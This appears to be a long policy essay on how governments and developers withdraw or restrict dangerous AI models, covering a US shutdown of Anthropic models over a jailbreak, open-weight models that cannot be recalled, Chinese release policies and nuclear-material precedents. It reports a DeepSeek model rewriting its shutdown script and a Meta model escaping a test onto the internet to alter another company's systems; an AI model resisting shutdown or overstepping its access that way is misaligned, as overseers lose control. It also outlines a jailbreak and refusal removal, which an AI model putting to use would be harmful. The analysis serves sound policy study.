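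On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official said the government spent hours early Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

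The models were still running at 5:21 p.m., when a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. That evening Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers. It later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The public had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the telephone call, whereas getting the uranium out of Kazakhstan had taken almost a year.

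The directive did not bar Americans, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government wanted Fable gone for everyone and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. That is plausible, since officials had first asked the company to take the models down altogether.

### The conditions for getting the models back

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline although it had the stronger safeguards,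 presumably because anyone could sign up for it.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to his letter, as described in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that he gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

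Anthropic's own, longer list of promises included giving government evaluators early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique Amazon had found. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

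A 1% failure rate matters less when the provider hosts the model, because it can see the blocked attempts and close the attacker's account. If attackers could try as often as they liked, someone who made 300 attempts might expect up to three to get through. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to catch such attempts.

The government paid nothing for any of this. Its bargaining power came from keeping a commercial product off the market, which cost Anthropic sales every day.

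### Was the danger great enough?

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. One official expected the lockdown to last until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps a few weeks. If a model can find unknown flaws faster than people can repair them, even a short delay gives defenders time to catch up, provided attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere.

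Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic was judging its own product, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the comparison. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, called the government's response "way out of line" with its contents.

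These tests show that this jailbreak gave attackers little help, but Fable might still have been vulnerable to a better one. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous behaviour. The government therefore had reason to worry about the model in general, but the public evidence suggests it had weak grounds for an emergency shutdown over Amazon's report.

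Many cybersecurity specialists thought the shutdown did more harm than good. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse it. More than 80 people had signed by 14 June, and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Their argument is strongest for Mythos, because Anthropic had given it only to organisations doing defensive work. The government seems to have accepted some of this, since it let Mythos return first.

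### An export that never leaves the building

Critics also objected to the legal method. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, without publishing a rule, that it needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this stretched the department's legal powers. One of the two powers he cited concerns military intelligence users in specific countries, but he applied it to every foreign national. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

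The government could answer that access lets a foreign user distill the model and so obtain much of it anyway. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt that this would work in court. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

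A better legal basis would not have settled when a model is dangerous enough to withdraw. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what standards and evidence he had used and whether unrestricted models could do the same things (Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed it and said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

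Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it and how easily they can learn about it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first two but high on ease of use, because it needed only a simple request. Officials could use such a score to decide when to act, but the companies drafting it have an interest in a high threshold for action.

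Congress could also write the power into law. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that two House members, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models after catastrophic incidents. It probably would not have covered Fable, because nobody had reported a catastrophe. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in statute. Such a process is needed regardless of who was right in June, because a company will probably one day insist that its model is fine and be badly wrong, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #2*.

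### GPT-5.6: restricting a model before release

The US government was less strict with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. In late June two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

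During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When a source described this as a green light from the government, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

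The official was right about the executive order, but OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose two models overnight. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

A staged release does much less damage than a shutdown because no one has yet built a product on the model. Some defenders can also start using it early. But officials decide who those defenders are, and critics called the choice of "trusted" companies unfair and opaque. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and said it should not become the long-term default.

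### Why this was an easy case

The June directive worked because the government knew who held the models and could punish the company for disobeying. Anthropic is based in San Francisco and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It thought the government had misjudged the facts, but it complied within about five hours of receiving the letter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offered Fable on their cloud services, are American companies too. A developer in a country that ignored American orders could have kept its servers running. Lutnick also could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded without disabling the chips it ran on.

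Even in this favourable case, the government could not remove only the users it was worried about. Anthropic might have avoided a complete shutdown if it had already verified its customers' identities, though they would have lost some privacy. But verification would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many companies build models into their own software, which forwards requests automatically. Anthropic can identify the company that pays, but may not know which employee typed the question, let alone that person's nationality.

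### The cost of depending on someone else's switch

Relying on a hosted model is risky because its developer can easily withdraw it. Fable's customers got no warning, and Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that many contracts did not cover what happened. Suppliers typically compensate customers for an outage of a few hours, and a very long one may let a customer end the contract, but this outage lasted 18 days, which falls between the two. The firm advises customers to make sure they can switch to another model.

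The US military has the same worry. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly restricted models might shut down during important operations (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority did not think Anthropic had bad intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

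Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had rejected a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic and were discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work, which she thought was inconsistent with a "genuine fear" of sabotage. Military Times reported that, after the Washington ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full appeals court.

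Lin's reasoning about the government's motives is persuasive, but the majority's worry about dependence applies even if no one intends sabotage. A supplier can change a hosted model or stop providing it for honest reasons, or because a government orders it to, as happened in June. An army could protect itself by contracting with several suppliers or by insisting on its own copy of the weights. With its own copy, it could keep using the model whatever the developer did, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, and there would be another copy of the weights to guard.

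## Open-weight models, which cannot be called back

Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours because every copy ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model on their own machines, even if the developer changes its mind or its government orders a shutdown.

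### Where the files go

Developers usually upload the weights and a licence to a hosting site such as Hugging Face, the best-known library of open models. The Chinese company DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and resell the model. Other people then set up mirrors, full copies that stay available if the original disappears. Some users compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, or train it further on their own data, and upload the result under a new name. Others keep private copies, and nobody knows how many exist.

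*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights are "shared globally in minutes". The largest models take longer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill about 2,800 gigabytes and take a little over six hours to download on a one-gigabit connection, so a government that reacted the next morning would still be too late to prevent copies.

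Developers of hosted models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters on their servers to check requests and answers. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters. According to MacCarthy, users can remove the refusals, sometimes within minutes.

The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the model don't get those filters and would have to build their own.

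MacCarthy also describes a test of a Chinese open-weight model that someone had already altered to stop it refusing requests. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, told the model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered. A beginner might not have been able to use the answer, given how few novices finished the core tasks in the Active Site trial. But if the model had been hosted, its developer could have noticed the question and closed the account.

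Nor can a developer repair a published model. It can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the dangerous one can keep it.

### One leak and two takedowns

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers only. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files were also on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download from each other instead of from a central server. By 10 March a programmer had one of the models running on a laptop. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

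Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it and soon uploaded it elsewhere, which the licence allowed.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for much longer. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a dataset used to train it included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, the company Runway removed the model's official page from Hugging Face, but this did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

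The takedowns disabled official links and broke programs that fetched the model automatically, which stayed broken until someone pointed them to another copy. This would inconvenience a business but hardly hinder a criminal. The three cases show that a developer cannot recall its own model. They are poor evidence about what a determined legal campaign could do, because these models were weak by today's standards and no government made a serious effort to suppress them.

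### Chokepoints after release

Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. These are places that many users have to pass through, such as a big cloud company.

Export controls are poorly suited to the weights themselves, and the US rule of January 2025 exempted published weights. Just Security explains that without such an exemption, developers would have to check each customer's identity, which would end open access, and the controls would still do little about misuse inside the United States.

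The table sets out where else a government could act.

| Chokepoint | What a government could require | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove the model and its modified versions | Private copies, file sharing, foreign sites |
| Cloud companies | Check customers and refuse to run the model | People with their own chips, foreign clouds |
| Chip sellers | Refuse risky buyers | Chips already sold, models small enough for ordinary computers |
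| Businesses that use the model | Stop using it or pay for the harm | Criminals and foreign states |
| Likely targets | Repair flaws and prepare for attacks | Targets without the money or staff |

Hosting sites can easily find exact copies of a banned model by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But changing even one number in a file changes its fingerprint, so somebody has to judge whether a renamed upload is the banned model.

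Cloud companies are a stronger chokepoint for very large models. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of Kimi K3 would fill 35 chips, and in practice a user would need five servers of eight chips each. Those 40 chips would cost $1.2 million to buy at $30,000 each, or $120 an hour to rent at, say, $3 each. Most people would have to rent, and the cloud company could ask who they are and what they are running. However, someone who compresses the model to half a byte per parameter would need only three servers. Smaller models also keep improving, so a given level of skill fits on cheaper hardware each year.

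Limits on chip sales have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies but did not stop DeepSeek from building competitive open-weight models, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). These limits do even less to stop people who only want to run a finished model.

Some American politicians would rather use liability. Lawfare describes a proposal to hold companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table". A large American host has money and a reputation to lose, so it would probably remove a model quickly. Making the developer pay for an attack would be much harder, because a private copy sends no records back and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

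Defending likely targets works whichever model an attacker uses. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to the business reporters Ding and Anderson. Once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't use it, even if they have a private copy of a model. Before the Chinese company Z.ai published its GLM-5.3 model in August, it warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Companies that make DNA to order can provide a similar defence against biological threats by checking what their customers ask for.

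### Should governments outlaw models that fail safety tests?

The US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a company's decision to publish its weights shouldn't excuse it from testing. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test that version less strictly.

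That part of the argument seems sound. If anything, an open-weight model needs stricter testing, because its developer cannot recall it after release.

The ban is more controversial. MacCarthy argues that reviews have no force unless a model that fails them becomes illegal. Critics reply that a ban would stop only honest companies, while criminals would download the model anyway. MacCarthy compares this with the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many governments have banned guns with good results despite that claim. Hosting sites and the big cloud companies are subject to American law, so a ban would leave dangerous models available only through illicit channels, which ordinary users would not use.

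Of MacCarthy's comparisons for open-weight models, pirated films and child abuse images fit better than guns, which police can collect and nobody can copy for free. Laws against such films and images have kept them off mainstream websites but have not eliminated them.

How much a ban would reduce harm depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a model. 9,000 are casual users who each do one unit of harm and would give up if the model vanished from ordinary sites. The other 1,000 are determined users who each do 20 units and would find a copy regardless. A ban would stop 90% of the misusers but prevent only 9,000 of the 29,000 units of harm, or 31%. A ban could be well worth having against scams and harassment, where casual users do much of the damage, but it would achieve much less against attacks by states and organised criminals.

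A ban would also need a good enough test of a model's danger to justify it. The dispute over Fable showed how far a government and a developer can disagree about how dangerous a model is. With an open-weight model, they have to settle that disagreement before publication, because the model cannot be recalled afterwards.

MacCarthy admits that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies and data centres, and proposes cooperation with China to close the gap. The two governments already work together against online scams and child abuse networks. They also held talks on AI safety in September 2026, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models*. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to pass American safety tests, which would give China a reason to cooperate.

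### The case for publishing

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter in July 2026 that warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models. They have commercial reasons to oppose such restrictions (Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on), but many of the arguments for openness are sound regardless of those interests.

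Defenders need models they can run themselves. A bank or hospital may not be willing, or legally able, to send its private code and records to another company's servers. Moonshot points to old software that rarely gets a security review and that its owners could now check with a downloaded model. A local copy also cannot disappear overnight the way Fable did for companies using it to find flaws.

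Outsiders can examine an open-weight model far more thoroughly than a hosted one. They can test it without filters, study its internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on the same version. This scrutiny is valuable partly because developers publish so few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from China's nine leading AI companies and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. But scrutiny after publication comes too late to keep a dangerous model private, so it helps mainly with later models.

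From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion* points out that poorer countries benefit from models that are cheap and easy to adapt. A university can adapt an open model to a local language that no large company considers profitable. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expect the wide adoption of Chinese open models to change which countries have access to AI and whom they rely on. A country that builds its health or school services on a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that a foreign government will have the model switched off.

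Most of these benefits do not require the most dangerous abilities. A model for translating school lessons does not need to be able to write attacks on the Linux kernel. Security work is an exception, because defenders and attackers use the same skill to find flaws. These differences are a good reason to judge each model separately, as Just Security recommends, and to look for ways to publish models without their most dangerous abilities.

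### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the hacking lessons

Moonshot tried to do that in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

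Filtering of this kind is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, so a user only has to remove the refusals. If the model never learned the skill, the user has to train it to do so, which takes suitable data, chips and people who know how to train a model.

Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model supplied. It had three attempts at each task.

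| Version | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| With filtering, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |

Filtering doubled the model's failures, but the released version still solved four out of five tasks. The Indian Express reported that it also did better on these tasks than Kimi K3. Moonshot's filtering had therefore slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it.

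An attacker can make up much of the difference by trying again. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the results would imply about 54% per attempt without filtering and 43% with it. An attacker making five attempts with the filtered model would then succeed at least once 94% of the time, more often than with three attempts on the unfiltered one. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some are probably beyond the filtered model however often it tries. But for many targets an attacker would need only an extra attempt or two, and an attacker who runs the model at home has no account that a provider could close to stop them.

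Deeper filtering would presumably remove more of the skill but make the model somewhat worse at ordinary programming. General coding practice teaches a model a good deal about how programs fail, so there may be a limit to how far filtering can separate the two abilities. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method removes the risk completely.

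Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, 11 days after the model went online. That left a short period in which Moonshot could still have withheld them if users of the hosted version had found something alarming. Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

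### Chinese companies start to hold back

In August 2026 Chinese developers were still publishing one strong open-weight model after another, and President Xi Jinping had said in July that openness should be encouraged (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). But officials had been worrying about the risks for some time. In September 2025 China's main AI standards body issued a non-binding framework that covered the abuse of open-source models and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, thought it might preview future standards and possibly regulations.

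In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls and invited public comment. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. Ding and Anderson report that language models considered "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. Because a published model is available in every country at once, final rules that treat publication as an export would in effect determine which weights a Chinese company can publish at all. The United States has so far avoided that step.

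By November companies were already limiting what they released. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Alibaba launched the new version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. It still opened a smaller Qwen model, which TechNode reported on the same day that it published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Keeping the largest model on its own servers and publishing a weaker one lets a company serve most users while limiting what attackers can take. It also protects the company's sales, so safety may not have been the only motive.

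DeepSeek went further on 3 December by publishing general conditions for releasing weights. Its 12-page policy treats putting a model online and publishing its weights as separate decisions. DeepSeek compares each model with other companies' models and assigns it a level in each of four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

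| Level | Ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented margin of safety |

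A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. The company tests every candidate for open release without server filters, which is the right test because strangers will run the model that way. Under its policy, DeepSeek also prefers safeguards that still work after publication, according to the Chinese account by 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

The policy leaves DeepSeek a lot of discretion. It relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, and does not commit the company to publishing the analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's managers and teams, and can invite outside experts. The red lines come from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with a Shanghai laboratory. Concordia also ran the shutdown test that DeepSeek commissioned, so the main outside check on the company isn't fully independent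 of the company's rules.

Comparing a model with others creates another problem. Once any company publishes a very dangerous model, every slightly weaker one falls into L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment. This makes some sense, since an attacker could use the stronger model anyway, but it lets the least careful company effectively set the standard for everyone else. DeepSeek says it will record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which might catch the problem if the committee takes it seriously.

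By 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). Users had already saved copies, so the text is still available, but it is unclear whether the company still stands by it.

### What a delay is worth

A developer that withholds its weights cannot keep attackers from such abilities forever, because someone else will probably publish an equally capable model. If that happens after *g* months, and publishing the weights would cause *h* of harm per month beyond what existing open models already make possible, withholding them avoids at most *g* × *h* of harm.

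Moonshot's statement about K3.1 Pro gives a recent estimate of *g*. If the best open models trail closed ones by at least three months in hacking, publishing the weights of a leading closed model would give attackers its hacking capabilities at least three months sooner. Suppose publication would cause $10 million of damage a month and bring $4 million a month in benefits that a hosted version could not provide. Withholding the weights for three months would then avoid up to $30 million of damage and give up $12 million of benefits, so it would be worth up to $18 million.

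If a model is weaker than one already available for download, *g* is zero. Withholding the weaker model prevents no harm and gives up its benefits, which is the logic behind DeepSeek's first level.

The calculation so far assumes that each month is equally dangerous. In practice the first months are usually the worst, because defenders have not yet repaired the flaws that the new model can find. Suppose the damage starts at $10 million a month and falls by 20% each month as repairs proceed. The total damage is $50 million, and the first three months account for $24.4 million of it. If defenders can use the hosted model to make repairs before anyone publishes an equally capable one, a three-month delay avoids almost half the damage. If they start repairs only after publication, the damage arrives three months later and is just as large. A delay is therefore worth much more when the developer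 gives defenders early access.

For rare disasters, the chance of harm matters more than the monthly average. If open weights added a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of a pandemic that killed a million people, withholding them for three months would save about 3,000 lives on average. Few of the ordinary benefits of openness would outweigh that. But nobody can measure such a small probability with any confidence, so people who disagree about open weights can choose different numbers.

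The value of *g* also depends on what other developers do. At least seven Chinese companies now produce very capable models and publish their weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026). Suppose one of them withholds a model, and the other six would each publish an equal one, the first after 3 months and the rest after 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12. Withholding then gains three months. If the quickest rival also holds back, the gain rises to only four months. It reaches 12 months only if the five quickest rivals all hold back.

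A Chinese export rule could restrain all seven at once, which no company's own policy can do. It would not bind Meta or any other developer outside China, so one of them might still release an equally capable model.

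## When the holder refuses: pressure and force

A holder can refuse, as South Africa has for years. An outside government then has to accept the refusal or try to overrule it. The table lists six ways to overrule a refusal, roughly from mildest to most violent.

| Step | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Money and imported parts | Material, plants and people |
| Blockade | Most trade by sea | The same, and a holder with little else to bargain with |
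| Sabotage | Some machines, for some months | The designs, and the staff who repair the machines |
| Killing experts | What those people knew and had not passed on | Their files, students and colleagues |
| Air strikes | Buildings and machines | Skill, buried material and anything hidden |
| Seizure | The material itself | Skill, and anything the holder concealed |

Seizure is rare because it requires control of the place where the material is. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council made it surrender all its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left the country in 1994. Few governments will go to war over a single site, so they usually try to influence the holder's decisions or interfere with its equipment.

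### Iran's uranium, from 2015 to June 2025

Outsiders first dealt with Iran's uranium by agreement and later by force, which allows an unusual comparison.

Iran had fewer than 200 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2003. By 2013, after years of sanctions, it had about 19,000. The sanctions had hurt the economy without stopping the programme, but they gave Iran a reason to bargain. Under a deal signed in 2015, Iran sent 97% of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted unusually thorough inspections, according to Bunn's *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* (2026). In return, it got relief from sanctions.

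President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began breaking the limits a year later, at first only in ways it could quickly undo, according to the Arms Control Association's *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran for 2025*. In April 2021, there was an explosion at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which Iran blamed on Israel. Days later, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%.

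Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium by 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% U-235, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The 60% material was less than 5% of the stock by weight, but it was by far the most dangerous part because it was already close to weapons grade. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are U-235. To reach 60%, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms, and to reach the 90% used in weapons, it has to remove only about 4 more. The 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of U-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb.

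### Damaged plants, missing material

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. Together, the strikes damaged seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, including the big enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Trump called this "obliteration", but in July 2026 he vowed to bomb another suspected site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026).

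The strikes seriously set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% and some of its centrifuges probably survived the strikes, according to Davenport (2025) in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed much of the stock was in tunnels at Isfahan.

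The attacks certainly left inspectors unable to say where Iran's enriched uranium was. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began and soon withdrew its staff for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation by law. Inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June. They had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day Israel attacked.

Further pressure did not get the inspectors back in. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. When Britain, France and Germany had UN sanctions restored later that month, Iran said it would suspend the arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. It cancelled the arrangement in November, on the day the IAEA's board demanded full compliance. But Iran may never have meant to honour it,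 since an IAEA report that month found that Iran had taken no steps to do so.

On 26 February 2026, at talks in Geneva, Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years, stop accumulating enriched uranium gas and accept broad inspections. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* bases this account on officials' descriptions of the proposal, which the association had not seen. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April.

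Iran then made its uranium harder to reach by collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances (Crissy, 2026, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*, citing CNN). American intelligence sources thought this might also help Iran claim that it could not reach the uranium either. Project Sapphire's team needed four weeks to pack a similar amount with the host's full cooperation. A raiding party at Isfahan would have to clear mines and rubble first, probably under fire.

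### A framework that lasted three weeks

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum to end the war. Its main terms, published in Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026), were these:

- Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons.
- The two sides would agree on what to do with the enriched uranium, and the minimum would be down-blending it in Iran under IAEA supervision.
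- The United States and its regional partners would draw up a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild and develop Iran.
- Negotiators had 60 days to reach a final deal, and could extend that by mutual consent.
- The United States would lift its naval blockade within 30 days and let Iran sell oil at once, and Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz to commercial ships.

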